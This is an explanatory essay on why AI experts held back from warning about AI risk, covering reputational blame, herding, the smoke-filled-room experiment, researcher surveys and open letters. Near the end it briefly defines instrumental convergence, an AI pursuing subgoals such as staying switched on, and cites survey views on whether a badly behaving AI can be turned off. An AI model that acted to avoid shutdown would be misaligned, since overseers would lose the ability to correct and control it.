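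The simulation shows why modest average differences might matter, though it cannot show that real experts behave this way. A small increase in the fear of blame could silence a whole group if it affects the person who would have spoken first. Following the first speaker can also spread a mistake, since that person may be the one who has most overestimated the danger.

Objective evidence also made people more willing to warn. If an asteroid is visible, anyone can confirm that the danger was real, so the person who pointed it out has little to fear if it misses. Most estimates of the danger from future AI systems depend much more on judgment and long arguments, so listeners have to trust the expert. People who want safety work to start now are at a particular disadvantage because they are asking for it before the dangerous systems exist, when there is the least evidence to show. An expert who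 waits for clear evidence risks less embarrassment, but the warning may come too late for preparations that take years.

Experts can protect themselves to some extent by stating how likely they think the danger is. Caviola and colleagues found that when a danger did not appear, participants judged the person who had warned of it more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had included its likelihood. Jared LeClerc and a co-author similarly found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snowstorms and icy roads if the warnings gave a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

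This seems to conflict with Davies's model, in which experts protect their reputations by keeping advice simple. But the added detail in a precise rule for when to act gives experts more ways to be wrong, while a 5% estimate is compatible with nothing happening. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* urges listeners to remember this and to ask whether the probability was high enough to justify precautions.

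Listeners have some reason to be wary of warnings. In *how much should the ideal person*, worldspiritsockpuppet points out that they don't want to give an alarmist an excuse for any number of alarms. An alarmist can always say that each danger was unlikely anyway, but this excuse becomes less believable as the failed warnings add up. If someone gives 20 unrelated warnings and puts each danger at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of them comes true, so that result is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high. With 60 such warnings, the chance falls below 5%, and if none has come true, listeners can reasonably conclude that the estimates were too high. But few experts give 60 separate warnings of catastrophe in a career.

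### Do people blame silence as much as a false alarm?

Fear of blame should make experts too quiet only if they expect more blame for speaking than for staying silent, after weighting each by its likelihood. No published experiment seems to have compared the two directly. Caviola and colleagues' study of outcome bias compared a warning followed by disaster with a warning followed by nothing. A full test would add an expert who believed in the same 5% risk but said nothing, again with and without the disaster. It should also vary whether the public learns what the silent expert believed, because people cannot blame someone for hiding a belief they never hear about.

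The missing comparison may not change the conclusion for very unlikely dangers. By the threshold formula in the previous section, an expert who cares only about reputation will warn of a 5% risk only if being right matters more than 19 times as much when the disaster happens as when it doesn't. At a ratio of 10, the expert would still stay quiet. For a 25% risk, the ratio only has to exceed 3, so an experiment could settle whether reputation encourages or discourages a warning.

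*By chance or by choice* offers indirect evidence. Its participants judged whether other people's results came from luck or from their decisions. They attributed good results to luck more than the evidence justified but judged bad results about right, so decision makers received less credit for success than blame for failure. This bias might discourage warnings only slightly, because experts would lose credit for correct reassurance as well as for correct warnings. In the earlier example, halving both kinds of credit would raise the expert's threshold for warning only from 30% to 31%.

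In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) studied how much people would pay for warning signals that made different kinds of error. When a danger is rare, a signal has many more chances to give a false alarm than to miss a real threat, so buyers should pay particular attention to false alarms. Participants did not lower their offers enough to account for false alarms when the danger was rare, or for missed warnings when it was common. The economists think the best explanation is that people don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

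If people judged experts as they judge signals, with equal blame for false alarms and missed events and equal credit for correct warnings and correct silence, an expert concerned only with reputation would warn only of events that were at least 50% likely. But people may be less forgiving of experts than of signals, because they can suspect an expert of wanting attention or money.

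## Why do experts wait for others to speak first?

An expert may not warn of a danger if colleagues seem calm, and this can happen in two ways. One is herding, in which the expert has evidence of danger but hides what they believe and repeats their colleagues' reassurance to avoid being wrong alone. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people are privately worried but each wrongly thinks the others are not. Each looks calm, and the others take that as a sign that there is no danger. Unlike an expert who herds, an expert in this situation may honestly come to think that nothing is wrong.

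### Why is it safer to be wrong in company?

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the best-known model of herding for the sake of reputation. It shows that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore good evidence of their own. This is bad for society, but it can be rational for managers who care about their reputations in the job market.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers receive useful evidence about whether the investment will pay, while the others receive noise that looks just like evidence. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that two able managers tend to receive the same evidence, while the noise that two poor managers receive is unrelated. The first manager follows the evidence. The second compares the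 first manager's choice with their own private evidence before choosing. Employers later learn how things turned out and revise their opinions of both managers.

Two able managers would usually agree, so when two managers disagree, employers suspect that at least one of them lacks ability. When both make the same mistake, employers can suppose that both are able and that the evidence was misleading.

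An example with AI experts in place of managers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a danger has an even chance of being real, and listeners start by giving each of two experts a 50% chance of being able. An able expert's evidence is right 80% of the time and the other kind's is right half the time. Two able experts always receive the same evidence. The first expert advises calm, but the second has evidence of danger. If listeners take both statements as honest reports, they will end up giving the second expert these chances of being able:

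| What the second expert does | Danger proves real | Danger proves unreal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 46% | 65% | 56% |
| Warns alone | 53% | 13% | 33% |

If the second expert agrees with the first and both are wrong, the second expert's reputation falls by 4 percentage points. If the second expert warns of danger alone, it falls by 37 points when the warning is wrong and rises by only 3 when it is right. The two experts' evidence cancels out, so the danger is still equally likely to be real or not, and the second expert does much better on average by hiding the evidence and agreeing. Listeners may realise that second experts copy. They then learn nothing from the agreement, and the expert's reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than the average of 33% from warning alone.

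If later experts reason the same way, a hundred of them will repeat whatever the first one said. Their unanimous advice will be right 65% of the time, which is how often a randomly chosen expert has the right evidence. If all hundred had reported honestly, listeners could have identified the view that the able experts shared, which is right 80% of the time.

If the first expert in this example had warned instead, a second expert with reassuring evidence would have had the same reason to repeat the warning. Herding can therefore explain why experts agree, but on its own it does not explain why the view they copied was that AI safety work was premature.

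Herding depends less on correlated evidence than Scharfstein and Stein thought, according to *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000). They show that, except in special cases, herding can occur in the same model without correlated evidence. If able experts in the example instead receive independent evidence, the second expert has nothing to gain from copying the first. But a third expert who has evidence of danger, and has heard two colleagues advise calm, can expect to end with a reputation of 50% by agreeing and 40% by warning, because the colleagues' advice makes it more likely that the calm answer will turn out to be right.

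These results apply to hypothetical experts who care only about looking competent. Some real experts are rewarded for standing out from their colleagues, which discourages herding. The penalty for disagreeing should also be smaller in a field that everyone knows is divided, because listeners don't expect competent people to agree.

### How can a whole group miss a danger that each member has noticed?

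Bibb Latané and John Darley ran the best-known experiment on this question in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and some sat in groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | Reports of smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% of participants |
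| One participant with two calm actors | 10% of participants |
| Three participants | Someone reported it in 38% of groups (3 of 8) |

If people in the groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as people who were alone, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of groups. Only one of the 24 people in these groups reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only three ever did.

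A participant who sat with two calm actors had some reason to relax, since the calm of two people who have looked at the smoke is normally evidence that it is harmless. The groups of three are more troubling because nobody in them knew the smoke was harmless, but each person could see two others who seemed to think it was.

People who stayed in the room tended to say afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. Latané and Darley were inclined to believe them, and thought the others' calm had changed how they interpreted the smoke. They may instead have suspected a fire and been embarrassed to say so, which is closer to herding. The experiment cannot easily separate the two explanations, because someone who wants to avoid looking frightened may also convince themselves that there is nothing to fear.

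A third explanation, unrelated to the first two, is that experts expect someone else to speak. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they believed that four other people could hear it too, even though the others could not see how they responded. They could not have been worried about looking foolish in front of the others, so they may have assumed that someone else would deal with it. An AI researcher who leaves warnings to the safety specialists may be making the same assumption.

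The smoke experiment is therefore good evidence that a group can respond worse than its members would alone, but weaker evidence about why. It also included only eight groups, and the participants had only minutes to react, whereas experts have years to talk to each other, read each other's work and answer surveys. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Katja Grace disagree about whether these exchanges are enough to correct the mistake.

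### Will any event make it safe to worry about AI?

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in 2017, in response to people who thought general AI was too far away for useful safety work. They seemed to expect that some later event would make it clear to everyone when to begin. He argued that no such event would come.

He noted that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. But an alarm creates what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it is ringing, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. People can then walk out without looking foolish. He argued that the signs of general AI would only ever be like smoke, each open to dispute, so anyone who acted on one would still risk embarrassment.

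One reason is that a technology can look distant until it is very close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. People outside the leading project know even less about the timing than its members, because the date depends on the best knowledge in the field, which most experts lack.

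Yudkowsky also thought that researchers judged how far away advanced AI was by how hard their own work felt. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because nobody pays researchers well to do what has become easy. Yet tools improve so quickly that he estimated one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Whenever a machine passes a famous test, people can reply that the test was easier than it looked, as many did about chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

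Yudkowsky recalled a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that general AI was very far off, while two said nothing. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers. One predicted that no system would reach 80 or 90% in that time on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new result fell short of that level but came closer than the panel's tone had suggested. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's earlier confidence had been partly for show. That is possible, but careful people also hesitate when asked for a precise prediction in public.

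Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where he asks for a plan. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Someone might reasonably say that most of the preparation should happen later, but they should then be able to say what will be done and when. An expert without such a schedule may just be procrastinating. Hanson partly meets this demand, since he proposed tracking AI's progress on a list of hard problems to decide when to build the field of AI safety.

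The historical examples are weaker. Yudkowsky chose two famous cases in which a technology arrived sooner than experts expected, and he grants that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. The cases show that experts are poor judges of how far off a technology is, which is a reason to allow for an early arrival. They don't show that early safety work would be useful, which Hanson doubts for separate reasons.

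Events since 2017 have supported the claim that the signs would stay open to dispute. AI systems have passed one test after another, and forecasts of general AI still range from a few years to many decades. Yudkowsky's more specific prediction held up less well. He listed the signs that would finally convince leading scientists, including an AI that seemed clever in conversation, which he thought would already be general AI. ChatGPT seemed clever to many users in late 2022, but most experts did not conclude that general AI had arrived. Although ChatGPT fell well short of a fire alarm, it made the dangers of general AI easier to raise, and experts began to discuss them much more openly.

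### Do people need a fire alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, took no position on whether such an event would come for AI, but replied that people seldom wait for one, even in a fire. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and participants sitting with calm actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a safety vest told them to leave.

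Grace thinks real alarms work in several ways. They wake sleeping people, make an unbearable noise, and give a cautious person an excuse to leave other than their own nerves. In a school or dormitory, they also show that someone in authority expects everyone to leave. Most of these effects can help a little at a time, and none requires everyone to agree at a single moment.

In her account, people usually respond to a danger by comparing impressions. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person sniffs and thinks so too, and a third goes to look. If one remark is received well, the next person can show slightly more concern. Eventually someone states the problem plainly and accepts the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. Something similar happened in Caviola and colleagues' simulation, where one warning set off others.

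She lists six dangers that people came to worry about without anything like a fire alarm:

| Danger | How concern developed, according to Grace |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Different people point to different alarming events, and no single one persuaded everybody |
| Damage to the ozone layer | A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences led to national bans on the chemicals responsible, but smaller groups had already been worried and investigating |
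| Recombinant DNA | A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and concern grew until the Asilomar conference, with other scientists opposed until the end |
| Covid | Concern rose and fell in waves, with wide differences between individuals |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima was the most natural moment for a shared response, but it's unclear what action it called for |
| AI | The median machine-learning researcher in a large survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome |

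The ozone and DNA cases best support Grace's argument, because early worriers helped bring about a collective response in both. She says she knows little about some of the other cases. All six dangers attracted concern, so the list cannot show how often a group stays calm until it is too late. Covid and climate change suggest that the response can come late even when many people are worried. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5% may or may not think that is serious enough to act on.

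Grace's account describes what happened next with AI better than Yudkowsky's does. Concern spread through surveys, public letters, demonstrations of new systems and statements by respected scientists, and no single event freed everyone from embarrassment about voicing it. But Grace says little about how fast concern spreads, which matters most to someone who wants safety work to start now. She did write that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that coordinated action would come too late.

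Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less about the remedy than about the fire alarm metaphor. Grace points out that people build fire alarms, and that they write evacuation rules long before any fire, when nobody can accuse them of panicking. A research field could similarly agree in advance that a certain test result means it is time to act. A researcher who then acted would be following a rule, which takes less courage than admitting to fear. Yudkowsky's objection would still apply to the choice of test, because experts would have to agree on what the result meant before they saw it.

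### Did AI researchers underestimate their colleagues' concern?

A survey should be able to detect pluralistic ignorance. If researchers are privately worried but think their colleagues are not, they will underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* among people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their NLP Community Metasurvey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

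Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing among five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The researchers analysed responses from 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. The first four statements below are about general AI and its effects, and the last two show how badly researchers could misjudge each other's views on other subjects.

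| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding general AI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward general AI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
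| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

On average, researchers were almost exactly right about their colleagues' concern about catastrophe and support for making general AI a priority. They underestimated how many colleagues expected enormous social change by 16 points, but that statement is about the size of AI's effects, and someone optimistic about AI could agree with it too.

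The first statement is the most relevant to the dispute about timing. More than half of these researchers wanted their field to study general AI and its risks when a well-informed colleague could still call the subject premature. But researchers could agree that the subject deserves priority without committing to a particular amount of work, and the statement covers benefits as well as risks.

The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are not. Across the survey, individual guesses were typically off by about 20 percentage points, partly because the bands were wide. For example, 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average guess was 35%, but nearly a third of respondents thought that fewer than one in five colleagues would agree. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI risk will feel nearly alone in a view that a third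 of the field shares. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic because they think the community doesn't value it and reviewers would reject the work.

The sample may not represent the field. More than half the respondents lived in the United States, about three-quarters used Twitter, and people who care about controversies were probably more likely to answer. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the true share who feared a catastrophe was below 36%, and researchers were overestimating how many of their colleagues shared that fear. The 36% could also be too low, since some respondents said they would have agreed with a comparison milder than all-out nuclear war.

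The survey is still the most direct test of pluralistic ignorance about AI risk, and its results are evidence against it, at least among NLP researchers in mid-2022. The survey cannot show what they believed about each other in 2012, when far fewer people discussed the subject. It also doesn't rule out herding, since a researcher may know that a third of the field is worried and still prefer that somebody else say so first. But herding should be weaker when researchers know their field is divided, because someone who warns alone no longer seems to have missed what every able colleague can see.

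### How does a joint statement make it easier to speak?

A joint statement lets experts speak without anyone having to go first. Suppose each of ten experts will warn of a danger only alongside at least three others. If they have to speak one at a time, nobody will start. If someone collects their names privately and promises to publish them only once four have signed, all ten can sign.

Signing together also divides the blame for a false alarm. In the earlier example, if a joint letter reduces the expert's loss from 2 units of standing to half a unit, the threshold for warning falls from 30% to about 18%. But signatories share the credit too. If the gain from a correct warning also drops from 3 units to 1, the threshold falls only to 23%.

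The wording of a call to start work also affects the reputational risk of supporting it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter signed by Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and others. The signatories called research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely, and said that researchers could pursue specific lines of work immediately. Their call to start now was gentle and emphasized AI's benefits and good engineering, so a researcher could sign it without appearing frightened. Grace describes the same technique at a party during the pandemic, where the host puts the drinks outside so that nervous guests feel free to leave a crowded room.

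In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They hoped to overcome this obstacle and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

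The preamble shows that the organisers believed people had been holding back, but not how many. If the NLP survey is a fair guide, AI researchers already had a reasonable idea of how divided they were. Politicians and journalists, who had no such survey in mind, may therefore have learned more about researchers' views from the statement than researchers did. The statement also gave worried researchers famous names to point to.

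The statement was easy to sign because it is a single sentence with no probability, date or policy. People could agree to it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. Those omissions also make it less useful as advice on timing. Signatories commit to treating the danger as a priority, but the statement doesn't specify which safety work should start now or whether AI development should slow down.

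"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 employees' letter, is about slowing AI development. Its signatures are evidence that people are willing to take a public position on that question, but they should not be counted as support for early safety work. Signing as a group also helps protect employees from retaliation, since an employer can punish one critic much more easily than a large group.

### Can signatures become herding?

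Once respected scientists have signed a letter, a colleague risks little by joining them and may have to explain a refusal. This makes later signatures harder to interpret. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers learn nothing from the second manager's agreement, because that manager would have agreed whatever the evidence showed. Readers likewise learn nothing from the signature of someone who would sign whatever their admired colleagues had signed. If most signers did this, a letter with a thousand names could reflect the judgment of only the first few dozen.

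Pluralistic ignorance can also lead people to sign a letter. Each signatory may assume that the others have studied the question carefully, just as each person in the smoke-filled room assumed that the others had good reason to stay calm. Nobody has shown how much of this happened with the AI letters. Many of the best-known signatories had written about the subject at length, so they probably weren't copying others, but some of the later signatories may have been.

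The way organisers collect names affects how much signatories copy one another. People who sign before they can see who else has signed have less to copy, although an organiser may tell them privately which famous people have agreed. A public list that stays open for months encourages copying, and so does a letter passed around a single office, where everyone can see who has not signed.

Even if everyone who signed a letter decided independently to sign it, the letter would leave out the people who disagreed. If the NLP survey was representative, about 2,300 of the roughly 6,300 eligible researchers thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. A letter signed by all of them would have looked like the view of the whole field, even though about 4,000 of their colleagues could have signed a letter saying the opposite.

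## What made "too early" a safe answer for AI researchers?

Herding could have spread warnings through the field of AI, but for most of the past half-century it did not. AI researchers had reason to find talk of human-level AI embarrassing, because their predecessors had promised it and failed to deliver.

### How did human-level AI become an embarrassing subject?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Chess encouraged this confidence because, as Hanson told AI Impacts, people in the 1960s assumed that anything able to play chess had to be smart, so a machine that mastered it could do everything else. They did not realize how many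 other kinds of task there were.

The British government cut its funding for AI after a critical report in 1973. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and a commercial boom in "expert systems" fell far short of their backers' promises. Many researchers responded by promising less and working on narrower problems.

By the early 2000s, even the choice of terms could be controversial. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he was preparing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", but knew the title was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

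The new name did not make the subject respectable. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, recalled the mood around 2007. Gil Press's *Artificial general intelligence or AGI a very short history* (2024) quotes him as saying that people who talked about general AI seemed "at best eccentric, at worst some kind of delusional, nonscientific character". Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the subject in job interviews to see how applicants reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers". Hannah Fry, who presents the Google DeepMind podcast, introduced him using his own phrase for how others had seen the subject, "the lunatic fringe".

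Legg may remember more scoffing than there was, since it makes his story better. But Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who has never been an alarmist, also remembers AGI as controversial. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he adds that nearly 17 years earlier he had co-organised a workshop on building human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Researchers could evidently discuss the subject in the 2000s, even if it made some of them look less serious.

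Legg, Goertzel and Ng were describing the stigma on trying to build general AI, not on worrying about it. But warning of a technology means supposing that it might exist, so people who worried about general AI shared the builders' bad reputation. They also suffered from the reputation of earlier warnings. Hanson pointed out that some people had been saying for 70 years or more that robots were about to arrive and make a mess of everything, so the public tended to see anyone with a new warning as another crank.

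### What did it cost to say "too early"?

In February 2015 a journalist asked Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, with people dying there, but working on the problem now would not be productive. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, too far off for him to know how to work on it.

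Ng kept using the comparison. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied it to "evil superintelligence". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard it at a technology conference in San Francisco, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) also reported it a year later. There is no sign that it harmed him, and Higginbotham ended her article by saying it was no surprise that he had no time to worry about killer robots.

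The answer was safe partly because Ng granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He would not have been wrong if they became dangerous in the distant future, and he would look wiser if they never did. Nobody alive in 2015 could expect to check a claim about the next few centuries. Legg took a bigger risk in 2011 when he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, because people will remember the forecast when that year comes. Ng's joke also made it harder to disagree with him, since anyone who wanted to start now first had to explain how they differed from someone worrying about overcrowding on Mars.

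None of this means that Ng was hiding a fear. He told the interviewer that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel Chinese and English text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He concluded that humans must learn very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas. Translation programs have improved greatly since then, but they still need far more text than a person does, so part of his argument stands.

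Ng was also willing to give a warning he believed. At the 2016 conference he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income or paying people to study. That prediction had a short deadline and could easily have embarrassed him. So although the Mars remark is good evidence that saying "too early" carried little reputational risk, it does little to show that Ng said it for that reason.

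### Why does always saying "no" build a good record?

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described a security guard at a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops getting up to check. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often. Alexander argued that some experts who are asked to spot rare exceptions likewise build excellent records by assuming there are none.

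His story about a volcano most closely resembles the dispute over AI. The volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes report that the lava looks odd, while their rivals always say there will be no eruption. After each false alarm, the queen punishes the honest experts and promotes the confident ones. Five hundred years later, only the confident ones are left to advise her successor, and the volcano erupts. The long calm is plausible, because a volcano with those odds has a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years.

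Judging experts by accuracy rewards the wrong one. Suppose two experts each judge 1,000 possible dangers, of which 10 are real. One says "no" every time. The other studies each case, catches 8 of the 10 real dangers and raises 40 false alarms. As in the earlier example, a precaution costs $10 billion and a disaster costs $1 trillion.

| | Always says "no" | Studies each case |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
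| False alarms | 0 | 40 |
| Correct judgments | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Cost to a country that follows the advice | $10 trillion | $2.48 trillion |

The expert who never looks has the better record but leaves the country with four times the losses. That expert's advice also gives the country no information. If the chance that any given danger is real starts at 1%, it is still 1% after a "no" from someone who always says "no". A warning from the careful expert raises it to 17% (8 out of 48), and reassurance lowers it to 0.2% (2 out of 952). Alexander adds that people who hear the same "no" from several experts may become much more confident because they don't realise that all the experts are following the same rule.

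Most experts never judge 1,000 dangers. If an expert judges only 20 in a career, there is an 82% chance that none of them is real. In that case, the expert who always says "no" is never wrong, while the careful expert has a 56% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that an expert who always said "no" would do badly if anyone kept proper score. Forecasting contests ask for probabilities and often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a real danger counts as 1 and no danger as 0. Lower scores are better. In the example, an expert who always said 0% would score 0.0100, while the careful expert, who said 17% with each warning and 0.2% otherwise, would score 0.0087. Mowshowitz is right that the careful expert would do better, but the difference is small.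 The expert who says 0% also has a perfect score until the first real danger arrives, and few experts who advise on AI have anyone scoring them.

Mowshowitz also defends a doctor in Alexander's essay who tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing to worry about. He estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in forty years and miss perhaps three cancers, one of them incurable, while sparing many other people needless tests and treatment. Reassuring everyone can be good policy when checking is expensive and rarely finds anything, but it is bad policy when a single missed case could be a catastrophe.

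AI researchers who said each year from 1960 to 2010 that human-level AI was not about to arrive were right every time, whether or not they had thought about it. Their record was good evidence about whether it would arrive the next year but weaker evidence about when to begin preparations that might take decades, and an audience could easily confuse the two questions. Alexander's stories don't establish how many researchers were following a rule and how many had looked carefully and found nothing to worry about.

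### What could a researcher build a career on?

Hanson told AI Impacts that academic life is mostly about proving you are impressive, and that academics neglect topics that don't let them do this. He thought AI risk might let them, because it raises new conceptual puzzles and offers new theorems to prove, and people worried about AI had already taken decision theory in directions that other theorists had ignored. If he is right, academic incentives favoured the most mathematical safety work but did little for training people or building a field, the kinds of early work Ord considered most valuable.

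Machine learning researchers usually earn each other's respect by beating earlier methods on a task that everyone can measure. Universities count the conference papers that report these results when they hire and award tenure, and funding agencies ask scientists from the same field to review proposals. Researchers trying to control a system that doesn't exist yet have no such task on which to test their methods. By 2022, making existing systems reliable was a respectable research topic, but colleagues still often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction.

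Even mild prejudice among reviewers would matter to a young researcher. In an invented example, a student submits four papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance if the topic is fashionable and a 15% chance if it is suspect. The chance of getting at least one accepted is 68% with the fashionable topic and 48% with the suspect one. For a student whose next job depends on a few such decisions, that difference is a reason to choose the safer topic, even without any fear of ridicule.

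The best record of what researchers said comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 75% thought at some point in the conversation that humanity would eventually build advanced AI. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later (some gave more than one answer), so for many of them "too early" simply followed from their forecast.

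Gates asked some interviewees whether they would like to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Those who declined said it was not their problem because they had other priorities, interests, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, and others felt they were too far from the leading research to be useful. Almost all the interested researchers said they would need to learn more and have either a more specific research question or some incentive to work on alignment.

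Fear of colleagues' contempt is not among these main reasons, although people may be reluctant to admit to it. The respondents seem more like busy specialists who saw nothing to gain by changing subject. A profession can keep people away from a topic just by rewarding them for working on something else.

Companies had their own reasons to welcome "too early". In a 2018 paper on scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool, Seth Baum judged that most such scepticism was honest intellectual debate. But he warned that AI companies could use it to avoid regulation, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used doubts about the harm their products did. He expected this to work well because the subject is so uncertain and there were already many sceptics. A company could publicise experts who already thought the danger was remote, without having to change anyone's mind, and the public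 would hear from more sceptics even though all of them were sincere. Baum was describing a possibility, so his paper is not evidence that companies had influenced what researchers were saying by then.

### Did researchers have better reasons for saying it?

Many researchers may have believed that human-level AI was far off because they knew how hard it would be to build. Hanson thinks people learn this through long experience. When a program masters the board game Go, an outsider may conclude that machines will soon be able to do anything, but a veteran can list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real-world problems. Hanson said in 2019 that almost all experienced researchers agreed that human-level AI was not close.

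Fear for their reputations does not easily explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were sceptical. They were among the field's most honoured scientists and could have survived some mockery, yet Legg told TIME that both had thought his forecast for 2028 pretty crazy. Both changed their minds abruptly in 2023 and began to predict human-level AI within five to 20 years. A natural explanation is that they had been sincere all along and the new systems persuaded them. But ChatGPT made the subject easier to discuss in public, so the timing is also consistent with speaking having become less risky.

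Bengio has since said he was slow partly because he had thought human-level AI was much further away. He also says that researchers want to feel good about their work, which makes it hard to accept that it could do great harm. This motive differs from fear of what colleagues will say, and tenure doesn't protect against it. He is also explaining his earlier views in hindsight, and people who have changed their minds often look for a flaw in their earlier thinking, even when it was reasonable on the evidence they had.

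Another possibility is that researchers had never studied the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Field's finding | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
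| Agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |
| Had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it | 63% |
| Knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well | 21% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The share who knew the idea at least fairly well was 21%, though the paper's abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it.

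Since 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of dangers from less advanced AI, or may have considered concern proper but not yet urgent. People who say "too early" can express both views without quite contradicting themselves.

Experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among the rest, 41% agreed. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments.

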